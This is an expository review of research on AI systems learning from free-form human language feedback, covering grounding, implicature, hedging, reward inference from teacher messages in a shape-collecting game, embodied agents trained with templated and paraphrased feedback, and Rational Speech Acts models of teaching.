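# Learning from free-form human language feedback: indirect wording and the grounding of words in task features

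## What a learner has to extract from a teacher's words

Research on learning from free-form language feedback studies artificial intelligence systems that improve from what people tell them in ordinary words. The person who gives the feedback is the teacher, and the system is the learner, which may be a robot, a character in a game or a chat assistant. The learner has to turn a sentence into a change in what it values or does, which is difficult because ordinary sentences rarely state that change outright.

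In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) give the example of a student who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. A teacher can mark the answer wrong, give the right one, or remark that the student forgot to carry the ten. The remark is the most useful because it identifies the cause of the error, which helps the student with other sums. But a student who does not know what "carry" refers to learns almost nothing from it, whereas marking the answer wrong would at least have shown that there was an error.

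### A robot, its owner and a reward function

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with the example of a household cleaning robot that has to learn where its owner wants it to recharge. If the owner finds it charging in the living room, as desired, they might say "Good job". If it is in the kitchen instead, they might point to the better choice ("You should have gone to the living room") or just complain ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen").

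Sumers and colleagues distinguish evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback. "Good job" is evaluative. It refers to what the robot just did, so a learner needs a record of its own recent behaviour to interpret it. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative. It refers to something the robot did not do, and the learner must work out what that would have involved. The complaint about the kitchen is descriptive. It picks out a property of situations, and it still applies later, when the robot is doing something else.

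A few definitions make this exact. A state is the situation the learner is in: where the robot is, where the owner is, how full the battery is. An action is something the learner can do there. A feature is a property of a state or action that the learner can represent, such as "the robot is charging". A reward function is a rule that scores how good each action is in each state, and here it stands for what the teacher wants. The teacher knows it and the learner does not. Sumers and colleagues give it a simple linear form:

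R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

Here s is the state and a is the action. φ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features are present, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there are two features, "the robot is charging", with a weight of +3, and "the robot is in the kitchen while the owner is there", with a weight of −5.

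| Situation | Charging | In the kitchen with the owner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging in the living room | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Charging in the kitchen while the owner cooks | 1 | 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Charging in the kitchen at night, alone | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The learner sees neither the weights nor the rewards, so it has to infer the weights from what the owner says. If the owner walks in to cook, finds the robot charging and says "Bad robot", the learner can conclude that the sum of the two weights is negative. Weights of +3 and −5 fit that remark, but so do −5 and +3, under which the robot should stay in the kitchen without charging. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is directly about the second weight and removes most of that ambiguity.

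The linear form limits a learner to wishes it can express with its list of features. A learner with separate features for "in the kitchen" and "owner present", but none for the combination, cannot represent this owner's wishes. No pair of weights makes each condition harmless alone and the two together bad, so the learner could not use even a perfect explanation from the owner.

### What language adds to ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

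Most earlier methods infer what a teacher wants without interpreting sentences. With ratings, the teacher approves or disapproves of each piece of behaviour, and an algorithm turns these signals into numbers for reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. With comparisons, the teacher picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and a model fitted to many such choices predicts scores for new behaviour. Developers have widely used comparisons to train chat assistants. With demonstrations, the teacher performs the task, and the learner either copies the actions or, in inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense.

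All of these leave the learner to guess at the teacher's reasons. A high rating for charging in the living room does not show whether the owner cares about the living room, the charging or not having a robot underfoot. More ratings in varied situations would eventually separate these possibilities, but a sentence can do so at once and can also describe a case that has not yet come up.

A learner has to interpret language feedback before it can use it. Comparisons and scores are relatively simple to use, as Hillier and colleagues observe, while the full richness of language has proved harder to exploit. Much current practice avoids this difficulty by discarding that richness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, from training on the whole critique to preference training, which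 reduces the judgement to a single number. If a teacher writes that one answer is better than another because it handles an awkward case, preference training keeps the ranking but discards the reason.

### Grounding

The learner has to connect the word "kitchen" with something it can detect before the complaint about the kitchen can change any weight. Grounding means linking words to the things, actions or features they refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the classic statement of the difficulty, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read them.

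Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so looking them up never reveals what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone with no first language, and he held that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in roughly that position.

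Harnad's proposed solution starts from perception. To call an animal a horse, a system needs to find features in the many shapes that horses cast on the eye that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. Elementary words name categories picked out in this way, and other words can then be defined by descriptions that use them. Harnad also warned that saying symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way" understates the problem, because most of the difficulty is in picking out what a symbol refers to.

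Research on feedback mostly needs to answer the practical question of whether a robot acts correctly on a word, rather than the philosophical question of whether the word means anything to the robot. A manufacturer who stores a floor plan in the robot, with one region labelled "kitchen", has linked the word to a feature by hand. On Harnad's view, the meaning would still be in the manufacturer's head, but the robot could follow an instruction to stop charging in the kitchen.

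Even the practical problem is hard when nobody supplies the labels. Tayal and colleagues describe a "grounding gap" that a more detailed instruction does not necessarily close, because the link from words to the task must be precise enough to act on. An instruction may refer to a long routine (making coffee), an intermediate goal (going to the kitchen) or a single movement (closing the gripper), and each needs a different connection between language and control.

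### Implicature and indirect speech acts

A learner that grounds every word correctly can still miss what the teacher meant. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by does not say that the garage is open, but his remark would be pointless if he believed it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be.

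Grice explained this by a cooperative principle, which says that people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of their conversation requires. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

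When a remark seems to break a conversational maxim, the hearer looks for a belief the speaker could hold that would make the remark cooperative, and takes the speaker to be conveying that belief.

Another of his examples is closer to feedback. A teacher recommending a pupil for a philosophy job writes only that the pupil's command of English is excellent and his attendance regular. Although both remarks are praise, the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher knows the pupil well and knows that more information is wanted, but has chosen not to give it. A learner that counted favourable words would mistake the letter for a positive judgement.

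According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. Both parties must have all of this available, and must know or assume that they do. That last condition is hard for a robot to meet, since its owner may have no clear idea what it knows. The inference can also be wrong, because a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause ("but it may be closed"), and sometimes several explanations fit a remark equally well. A literal learner uses only the conventional meaning of the words, so it avoids these risks but misses what the teacher implied. A pragmatic learner also draws on the teacher's choice of these words over others. Later researchers built formal models of how speakers make that choice.

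In an indirect speech act, the form of an utterance differs from its purpose. Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, gives the example "I want you to do it", which states the speaker's wishes but is primarily a request. "Can you reach the salt?" works similarly. According to a summary of the paper from the publisher John Benjamins, Searle's explanation is that nobody can sensibly request the salt without assuming that the hearer can pass it, so a question about that ability brings the request to mind.

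How much trouble indirect wording causes depends on what the learner needs to extract. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" contains no command, so a system that only executes commands could not act on it. A system that learns rewards can take the statement literally, because it expresses a preference. By contrast, the question "Can you charge in the living room?" is literally about the robot's abilities and reveals no preference.

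### Hedges

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, either in degree or in certainty. The study of hedges in linguistics goes back to *Hedges* (1973), in which Lakoff argued that sentences are often true to a degree, rather than simply true or false. A modifier such as "very" changes the claim itself. By Lakoff's rough estimates for American men of the time, a man of 5 feet 9 inches is tall to degree 0.55 but "very tall" only to degree 0.2.

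Other wording weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing the claim itself. *Hedging*, a survey of how linguists have used the term, traces the distinction to Prince, Frader and Bosk's study of how doctors talk to one another. "His feet were sort of blue" hedges how blue the feet were, while "I think his feet were blue" hedges how certain the speaker is.

Mild wording and expressed doubt should affect a learner differently. If the owner calls the kitchen "kind of bad", the weight might be −1 instead of −5. If the owner says "I think the kitchen is bad", −5 may be the right estimate, but the learner should be less certain of it, so that a later remark can easily change it. A system that records only one number per remark cannot represent this difference. In the work of Sumers and colleagues, a sentiment-scoring program rated "I think Yellow is bad" at −16 and "Not a good move"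 at −10, on a scale from −30 to 30. Their learner then treated every remark as equally reliable, so it could not interpret "I think" as doubt.

The distinction is also less clear in conversation than in examples. *Hedging* cites the linguist Skelton's objection that it holds only in the abstract, and lists motives for hedging that have little to do with degree or doubt. People hedge to be polite, to show respect, or to protect themselves in case they are wrong. An owner who says the kitchen is "maybe not ideal" may mind a great deal. A list of hedging words is not enough to tell whether someone is hedging, because the same expression hedges in one context and not in another.

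### Reference, attitude and generalisation

Suppose the owner now says, "Maybe not here while I'm cooking?" The learner has to answer three questions, and can get any one right while getting the others wrong.

- What do the words refer to? "Here" could mean the kitchen, or this particular socket.
- What attitude do they express? The remark has the form of a tentative question and may be a firm request.
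- How far should the lesson generalise? It might hold only during cooking, whenever the owner is in the kitchen, or in any room where someone is busy.

Mistakes about generalisation are the easiest to overlook. If the robot learns to avoid the kitchen altogether, it will behave correctly while the owner cooks each evening, so the mistake would not show up in an evening test. At night, though, it would fail to use a suitable socket there. How far feedback generalises also depends on the learning method. Tayal and colleagues stress that the same feedback can redirect a single answer and leave the model unchanged, or be used in training and alter everything the model does afterwards.

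Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Experiments in which people teach an agent in their own words show what teachers say, and because the experimenter sets the reward function, they can directly measure how much of it the learner recovered, though the tasks are small. Formal models of speakers predict which words a teacher with a given aim will choose, and these predictions can fail when compared with real choices. Tests of hedged and polite wording change the phrasing while holding the content fixed, which isolates attitude. Robot and game experiments bear mainly on reference, especially where nobody has linked the words to features in advance. Proofs establish when feedback would be enough to learn from under stated assumptions, but whether human teachers satisfy those assumptions has to be tested empirically. Records of deployed chat assistants contain far more varied remarks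 than a laboratory game allows, from people pursuing their own aims, but the researcher doesn't know the user's reward function and so can't check the learner against it.

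## Experiments in which people teach an agent in their own words

Sumers and colleagues (2021) built a two-player game in which each teacher received a reward function to convey in their own words.

### The game and what teachers wrote

In each pair, one person (the learner) steered a robot around a screen containing 20 objects, five in each corner. An episode lasted eight seconds, only long enough to reach one corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only coloured shapes, while the teacher also saw their values. After each episode, the teacher had unlimited time to send chat messages. Each pair played ten episodes, with new objects each time.

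An object's colour indicated the sign of its value, and its shape indicated the size. For one teacher, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. Shuffling the three colours and three shapes produced 36 reward functions. Each level had the same underlying values for every pair, and only the objects' appearance differed, so no teacher had easier levels than another.

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people (104 teacher-learner pairs) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid a bonus that depended on the learner's score. They kept pairs that went badly in the dataset. Some learners ignored their teachers, who wrote back in frustration, and some teachers misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages. Including these pairs makes the data messier than a curated set of instructions, and probably closer to what a household robot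 would face.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise and criticism as their learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, the trend reversed. Education researchers call such adjustments "scaffolding". Messages sent to competent learners are therefore a poor sample of teaching, because they contain too little of the descriptive feedback that beginners receive.

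The 6% figure for imperative feedback probably reflects this game more than how people teach in general. Sumers and colleagues point out that spelling out the best set of objects to collect is harder than saying which colours are good. In the kitchen example, where the right action is easy to name, "You should have gone to the living room" is about as short as any description. The percentages are approximate because they come from an automatic classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1).

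### From a message to a set of weights

The learner that Sumers and colleagues call "literal" processes feedback in five steps.

1. It splits each message at punctuation and treats every piece as a separate remark.
2. It scores the sentiment of the remark with VADER, a program for rating the tone of social media posts. VADER's output runs from −1 to 1, and the learner multiplies it by 30.
3. It classifies the remark as evaluative, imperative or descriptive, using a classifier that Sumers and colleagues trained on 685 remarks from pilot experiments.
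4. It extracts the features that the remark is about. For evaluative feedback, these are the features of the objects the learner just collected. For imperative feedback, they are the features of the objects in the corner that the teacher named, and for descriptive feedback, the colours and shapes that the teacher mentioned.
5. It updates its beliefs about the weights by Bayesian linear regression.

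In the last step, the learner holds a best guess and a variance (a measure of uncertainty) for each weight. All the guesses start at 0 with a variance of 25, which gives each weight roughly a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10. The learner then assumes that the sentiment score ζ is a weighted average of the true weights plus some noise:

ζ = f·w + noise, with a noise variance of ½

The list f records how much of the remark is about each feature, and its entries sum to 1.

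Sumers and colleagues do not work through an example, but their settings are enough to do one. Take "I think Yellow is bad", which has a sentiment of −16. The paper does not list the features in full, but the neural network that Sumers and colleagues also built outputs nine numbers, which fits one weight for each combination of colour and shape. "Yellow" then covers three features (yellow circles, squares and triangles), each with a share of ⅓. Starting from the initial beliefs, the standard regression formula changes the weight of feature k by

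25·f_k·ζ / (25·Σf_j² + ½) = 25 × ⅓ × (−16) / (25 × ⅓ + ½) ≈ −15.1

so all three yellow weights move from 0 to about −15.1. If "yellow" were instead a single feature with a share of 1, its weight would move to about −15.7, so the coding makes little difference to the size of the change.

The noise variance is tiny compared with the learner's initial uncertainty, so the learner roughly copies the sentiment score into the weights. A single remark pushes the estimate well below −10, the worst value any object can have. The noise variance is the same for every remark, so "I think" makes no difference.

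In the same calculation, the variance of the average of the three yellow weights falls from 8.3 to about 0.5, while the variance of each individual weight falls only from 25 to about 17. The learner is now confident that yellow is bad on average but has little idea which yellow shapes are worst, which is a sensible reading of the remark.

Evaluative feedback works less well because the learner has to guess which object the teacher disliked. Suppose pink is the good colour and yellow the bad one, and the learner collects two pink triangles worth 2 points each and a yellow square worth −9. The teacher writes "Not a good move", with a sentiment of −10. Pink triangles make up two thirds of what the learner collected, so their weight drops by about 11.6, while the weight for yellow squares drops by only 5.8, even though the yellow square caused the loss. Later remarks about other collections would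 gradually correct this error, but a description would have avoided it.

### Two pragmatic additions and a trained network

The pragmatic learner in this experiment is the literal learner with two fixed rules added. Sumers and colleagues based the rules on Grice's maxims and chose them as a simpler alternative to modelling how a speaker and a listener reason about each other.

Teachers often just wrote "pink circles" or "top left", and meant that these were good, so one rule has the pragmatic learner give remarks with no detectable sentiment a score of +15. The literal learner, as specified, treats a neutral score as evidence that pink circles are worth about 0, and its variance for that weight falls from 25 to about 0.5. If the teacher then adds a remark about pink circles with a sentiment of +17, the estimate rises only to about 8.4, whereas it would have reached 16.7 without the first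 remark.

Under the other rule, the pragmatic learner follows each update with a second one, which applies a sentiment of −30 to every feature the remark did not refer to. The reasoning is that a cooperative teacher mentions what matters, so unmentioned objects are probably not worth collecting.

That reasoning works well for "pink squares are great" but badly for "I think Yellow is bad". A person hearing the second remark would probably assume that the other colours were better, but the rule lowers pink and blue as well. How far they fall depends on a detail that Sumers and colleagues don't specify. If each of the six unmentioned features counts in full, their weights drop by about 5 and yellow remains the worst. If the learner scales their shares to sum to 1, as it does for other remarks, their weights drop by about 27 and end up below yellow's. The rule could still help overall because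 negative descriptions were rare in this game.

Both learners depend on hand-written rules, so Sumers and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the nine weights directly from a message and the learner's behaviour. The network turns each word into a list of 30 numbers, averages these over the message, adds counts of the objects collected, and passes the result through one hidden layer of 128 units. The researchers removed many high-scoring games so that the network would not learn a bias towards good scores, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers for training. They then rewrote each episode under all 36 reward functions, swapping the colour and shape words to match. They tested the network only on teachers and reward functions that were not in its training data.

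### How the learners scored with live teachers

Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 new teachers through Prolific, a service that finds research participants, and paired each with one of the three artificial learners. They also replayed the messages from the original human pairs to the same learners. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten episodes.

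| Learner | Teachers | Live teachers | Replayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Network | 55 | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner's advantage over the literal one is fairly well established. Across live and replayed games, the estimated difference was 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). But Sumers and colleagues added the pragmatic learner's two rules at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

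In a separate test, Sumers and colleagues drew messages at random from the whole collection and restricted the learner to one form of feedback at a time. The literal learner scored 40.6 with descriptive feedback, 38.7 with evaluative feedback and 16.7 with imperative feedback. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2, 50.4 and 31.7, respectively. Imperative feedback may do so badly because the learner gives credit to everything in the corner the teacher names, including objects the teacher would want it to leave alone.

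The design alone makes me doubt that 42.8 against 44.3 shows near-human understanding of language.

The human and artificial learners' scores are close but not quite comparable. Human learners saw their score and running bonus during the feedback phase, which gave them information about the reward function that no artificial learner had. Sumers and colleagues found this display necessary to keep people engaged. Other differences may have favored the artificial learners. People had to steer the robot within eight seconds, while the artificial learners chose one of the 124 sets of objects available on each level. The teachers also came from different platforms.

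The network did about as well as the literal learner with live teachers but beat it when the messages came from the whole collection. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network is vulnerable to the habits of individual teachers, which average out when many teachers contribute. They attribute its mishandling of descriptive feedback with negative sentiment, such as "I think Yellow is bad", to the rarity of such remarks, and expect more data to help. More data would not restore word order, which averaging discards, so the network still could not distinguish "pink is good, yellow is bad" from "yellow is good, pink is bad" if each arrived as one message.

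### What the word lists leave untested

The experiment tests interpretation much more thoroughly than grounding, because Sumers and colleagues did most of the grounding by hand. They chose shapes and colours that are easy to name and wrote patterns to catch the synonyms ("pink", "magenta", "purple", "violet"). Every imperative remark happened to refer to a cluster of objects, so patterns for the corners of the screen were enough. The network relied on the same kind of knowledge, since swapping words between reward functions requires a list of equivalent words. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a teacher referred to "the ones by the wall" or used a word nobody had anticipated.

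The features also cover everything a teacher in this game could want, so the game cannot show how a learner would perform if a feature were missing.

Even within the game, the method handles some natural remarks badly. Shape determines the size of a value and colour determines its sign, so a teacher might truthfully write "squares are worth a lot". The learner would raise its estimate for all squares, including those that subtract the most points.

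The score measures behaviour, so a learner that knows which objects are good and roughly how they rank can collect the right ones even if its weights are far too large. This is probably why copying sentiment into the weights works as well as it does. Oversized weights would be a more serious fault in a task where the learner had to trade one wish off against another, such as a quick charge against an owner's annoyance.

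### Informative and varied wording

Sumers and colleagues let teachers choose their own wording, but Xi, He and colleagues (2024) controlled it in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* to find out which properties of language help an agent learn. They varied informativeness (whether feedback comments on past actions, called hindsight, guides the next one, called foresight, or does both) and diversity (how many ways the feedback expresses the same content).

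The agents were decision transformers, models that predict the next action from a record of earlier situations, rewards and actions. Xi and colleagues added a sentence of feedback to the record at every step. To produce it, they ran an expert program alongside an imperfect agent and compared their actions. If the agent had moved away from its goal, they used a template for the hindsight remark, "You have gone to the wrong direction", and based a foresight remark, such as "Turn back", on the expert's next action. To vary the wording, they had the language model GPT-4 rewrite each template in 70 to 200 ways, depending on the environment.

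The four environments were a simulated home on a grid (HomeGrid), household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), a game about delivering a message while avoiding enemies (Messenger), and a simulated robot arm (MetaWorld). Averaged over all four, agents that trained without language scored 37.95%. Hindsight and foresight feedback from fixed templates raised this to 47.81%, and GPT-4's paraphrases raised it to 57.95%. Varying the wording therefore raised the score about as much as adding the templated feedback did.

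The reason may be that an agent trained on only one way of saying something learns very little about what it means. In Messenger, agents trained on only hindsight or only foresight templates did no better than agents trained without language. Xi and colleagues found that these agents struggled with the more varied wording in the test, and that training with paraphrases solved the problem.

Xi and colleagues also examined when a comment on a past mistake (hindsight feedback) is useful. They forced agents in HomeGrid to make an error and measured how often the next action was right. Hindsight feedback raised this rate from 37.6% to 46.2% after a navigation error, and from 37.4% to 41.8% after the agent wrongly picked up or dropped an object. The rate barely changed (23.5% to 24.8%) when the agent had used the wrong one of three ways to open a bin. Ruling out one action identifies the right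 one if only two are plausible, but an agent with three options still has to guess. A teacher's comment such as "Not a good move" has the same limit.

Agents trained on informative language also adapted faster to new tasks, such as hammering a nail after learning to assemble parts. When Xi and colleagues gave them irrelevant or misleading feedback at every step, the agents still did about as well as those trained without language.

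No people taught these agents at any stage. The training language came from templates and GPT-4's paraphrases, and GPT-4 also served as the teacher in the main tests, because human teachers would have been expensive and hard to recruit at that scale. GPT-4 chose when to send the agent a message and what to write using the true state of the environment and comparisons of the agent's actions with the expert's, whereas few human teachers know the best action at every step.

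Using GPT-4 for both paraphrasing and testing could also favour agents trained on its paraphrases. Xi and colleagues partly addressed this by testing each HomeGrid agent on the type of language it had trained on. The reported numbers are average rewards.

| Language in training | Test with matching language | Test with GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Hindsight templates | 0.260 | 0.246 |
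| Foresight templates | 0.305 | 0.262 |
| Both kinds of template | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases of both | 0.472 | 0.442 |

Matching the language helped every agent, but the agent trained on paraphrases remained well ahead, so familiarity with GPT-4's style does not explain the whole advantage. Human wording may still differ from GPT-4's in ways that matter more than the differences among GPT-4's own paraphrases. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may miss idioms, dialects and cultural references.

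The templates also contain very little descriptive feedback, meaning lasting statements about what the teacher wants, such as "pink squares are valuable". Their hindsight feedback is mostly evaluative, and their foresight feedback mostly names the next action. Descriptive feedback helped the pragmatic learner most in the shape game.

### Unscripted human teachers in 2025 and 2026

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) directly compares human-written and model-written teaching. Its 120 participants each played five of ten simple video games, in which coloured squares moved around a grid and players had to discover the rules. After each game, they wrote advice for someone who had not played it. Other participants and an artificial learner then received one of these messages before playing.

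Unlike the teachers in the shape game, these writers never saw the learner play, so they could not respond to its mistakes. They had also learned the rules by playing and could be wrong about them, whereas the teachers in the shape game could see the true values. The writers described how the game worked in 88% of the messages, how to lose in 74% and how to win in 64%. They made errors in 11%. A learner that copied each remark almost directly into its beliefs, as the literal learner did, would adopt those errors too.

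The artificial learner combines advice with its own experience. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a small program that can run as a game. It judges a candidate against the advice by describing the rules to a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) and calculating how likely the model would be to write that advice. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely if touching yellow kills the player. The learner judges a candidate against experience by replaying its own actions under those rules and checking whether the same events occur. The language model also uses the advice to suggest changes to the rules. Using a language model in these ways replaces both the word lists and the sentiment scores, although the set of possible rule types is still fixed in advance.

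Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial learner. Warnings reduced deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games. In one game, a person and an artificial learner also followed a false warning about green blocks, avoiding them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average.

The artificial learner improved more with advice from another artificial learner than with advice from people. Human learners showed no significant difference between the two. To check whether the gap arose because the model knew more about the games, Colas and colleagues had it write advice based on the human players' records of play. The artificial learner still did better with this advice than with what the players had written, so they attribute the gap to communication style. Human messages contained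 analogies ("orange is like terminator"), general strategies and expressions of confusion, which people could use but the artificial learner mostly could not.

"Style" may cover several things here. Colas and colleagues also report that people left out important rules they had discovered and described complicated ones imprecisely. The same language model also wrote the artificial advice and judged how likely each message was, so the learner had a much better model of artificial writers than of human ones. Whatever the causes, a learner's score with a language model as teacher, as in the experiments of Xi and colleagues, can overstate how well it would do with a person.

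Experiments with robots have since let people's words change more than a short list of weights. In *InterPReT* (2026), users with no special training gave an agent instructions, which changed the structure of its decision rule, and demonstrations, which set the rule's parameters. The agents were more robust in new settings. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people typed corrections to a robot arm, which used them to revise its internal representation of the task as well as its preferences. By the end of a series of corrections, the system had learned the intended reward.

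Some systems also let the teacher see what the learner has understood. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) had 20 people teach football tactics by demonstrating them and narrating their actions. The system explained what it had learned in the same form, and the teachers corrected it. Programs became 16.68% more complete on average, although most participants had time for only one round of feedback. The benefit varied a lot between teachers, with a standard deviation of 18.52, larger than the average gain.

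People who teach an agent in their own words do not always choose what to teach it. The experimenters chose the preference that participants had to convey to the robot arm, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. In *QuickLAP* (2025), where non-expert drivers corrected a car through language and steering, the researchers first showed each participant the driving behaviour to teach. Someone who has just seen the desired behaviour may describe it more clearly than an owner who is still working out what they want.

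When several people teach the same robot over a long period, their corrections can conflict, a problem the shape game avoided by giving each learner one teacher. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, built a robot that stores corrections from many users and tasks. A language model paraphrases each correction, and can turn "you hit the table while you were moving" into general advice about keeping a safe height. It later groups related corrections, removes repetition and contradictions, and uses the result to write new skills. On unfamiliar tasks, the robot succeeded more often than the comparison systems. Removing contradictions makes sense for skills such as opening a toaster door, where one correction may be wrong. It would be a mistake for preferences, because two owners who disagree about where the robot should charge can both be right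 about what they want.

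## Models of why teachers choose the words they do, tested against people

A dog's owner can give a biscuit as reinforcement, to make the dog want to repeat what it did, or as communication, to tell the dog that it did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed a task in which the two uses require the owner to act differently.

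Participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. After each step they gave feedback with a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. If a teacher rewards every correct step, a dog that interprets rewards as messages learns the route, but a dog that only wants treats learns to keep stepping forwards and back and never enters the house. Ho and colleagues call this loop a positive reward cycle. A teacher who meant the treats as incentives would avoid it by rewarding only entry into the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

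Thirty-six of 39 participants set up at least one such loop. The result held when the slider offered only physical treatment (36 of 40 participants) and when it offered only words (35 of 40). In a longer version, one dog gradually learned the route and then walked it perfectly for seven game days. Participants became less generous over that time but still rewarded the intermediate steps. By then it was no longer clear that the dog gained a net reward from the one loop the experiment checked, so the evidence is weaker for long training than for first encounters.

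People on the receiving end seem to think the same way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if both communicate the same thing.

A learner that treats rewards as messages still has to work out what they mean, because teachers can use the same reward to mean different things. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently to signal that the path was a good place to be. The pragmatic learner in the shape game handled such problems with two fixed rules, whereas the models below interpret feedback by considering what the teacher is trying to achieve.

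### Rational Speech Acts

The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's account of conversation into a calculation, the Rational Speech Acts model. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains the model with an example in which Alice tells Bob, "I ate some of the cookies." Suppose there were three cookies, and Bob knows only that she ate at least one. The model has three steps.

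1. A literal listener rules out whatever the words exclude: P_L0(w | u) ∝ L(u, w). Here u is the utterance, w is a possible state of the world, and L(u, w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 otherwise. "Some" is true of one, two or three cookies, so each gets a probability of ⅓. "All" leaves only three.
2. A speaker who knows the true state prefers utterances that serve her purpose: P_S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β·U(u, w)). U measures how useful the utterance is, and β how reliably she picks the best one. In the standard model, U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state. With β = 1, an Alice who ate all three cookies says "all" with probability ¾ and "some" with probability ¼. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option.
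3. A pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice: P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S1(u | w)·P(w), where P(w) is what he believed beforehand. On hearing "some", Bob weighs one, two and three cookies in the ratio 1 : 1 : ¼. The probability that she ate all three drops from ⅓ to 1/9.

With a more reliable speaker (β = 3), it drops to about 2%. Bob never becomes certain, which fits Grice's observation that a speaker can cancel an implicature.

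The inference depends on what else Alice could have said. If "all" had not been available to her, Bob could not have inferred from "some" whether any cookies were left. The alternatives are easy to list when there are only two words, but a teacher who writes freely has no fixed list, so anyone applying the model to real feedback has to make one up.

### A teacher who plans for the learner's choices

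The standard speaker wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. The teacher in Sumers and colleagues' model instead wants the learner to make good choices. This teacher is a mushroom guide advising tourists, who arrive knowing nothing about which mushrooms are worth picking. Each mushroom has a colour (green, red or blue) and a texture (spotted, solid or striped), and its value is the sum of two weights:

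- green +2, red 0, blue −2
- spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1

The guide can give an instruction, such as "take spotted red", or a description, such as "green is +2". A literal tourist follows an instruction if the named mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the tourist corrects that feature's weight, still assumes the others average zero, and usually picks the mushroom that now looks best.

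The guide sees only the patch the tourist is about to visit. The horizon H is the total number of patches where the tourist will pick a mushroom, one from each. The guide values an utterance by

U = (1/H)·U_present + (1 − 1/H)·U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch. U_future is the average of that expected reward over all 84 possible patches of three different mushrooms, since the guide does not know which patches will come next.

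Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). With the model's settings, these formulas give the following expected rewards per mushroom.

| Utterance | This patch (H = 1) | Average future patch | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take spotted red" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
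| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The instruction is ideal for a tourist who visits only this patch. "Green is +2" doesn't help that tourist, because nothing in the patch is green. The tourist has to guess, which gives an average of (1 + 0 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

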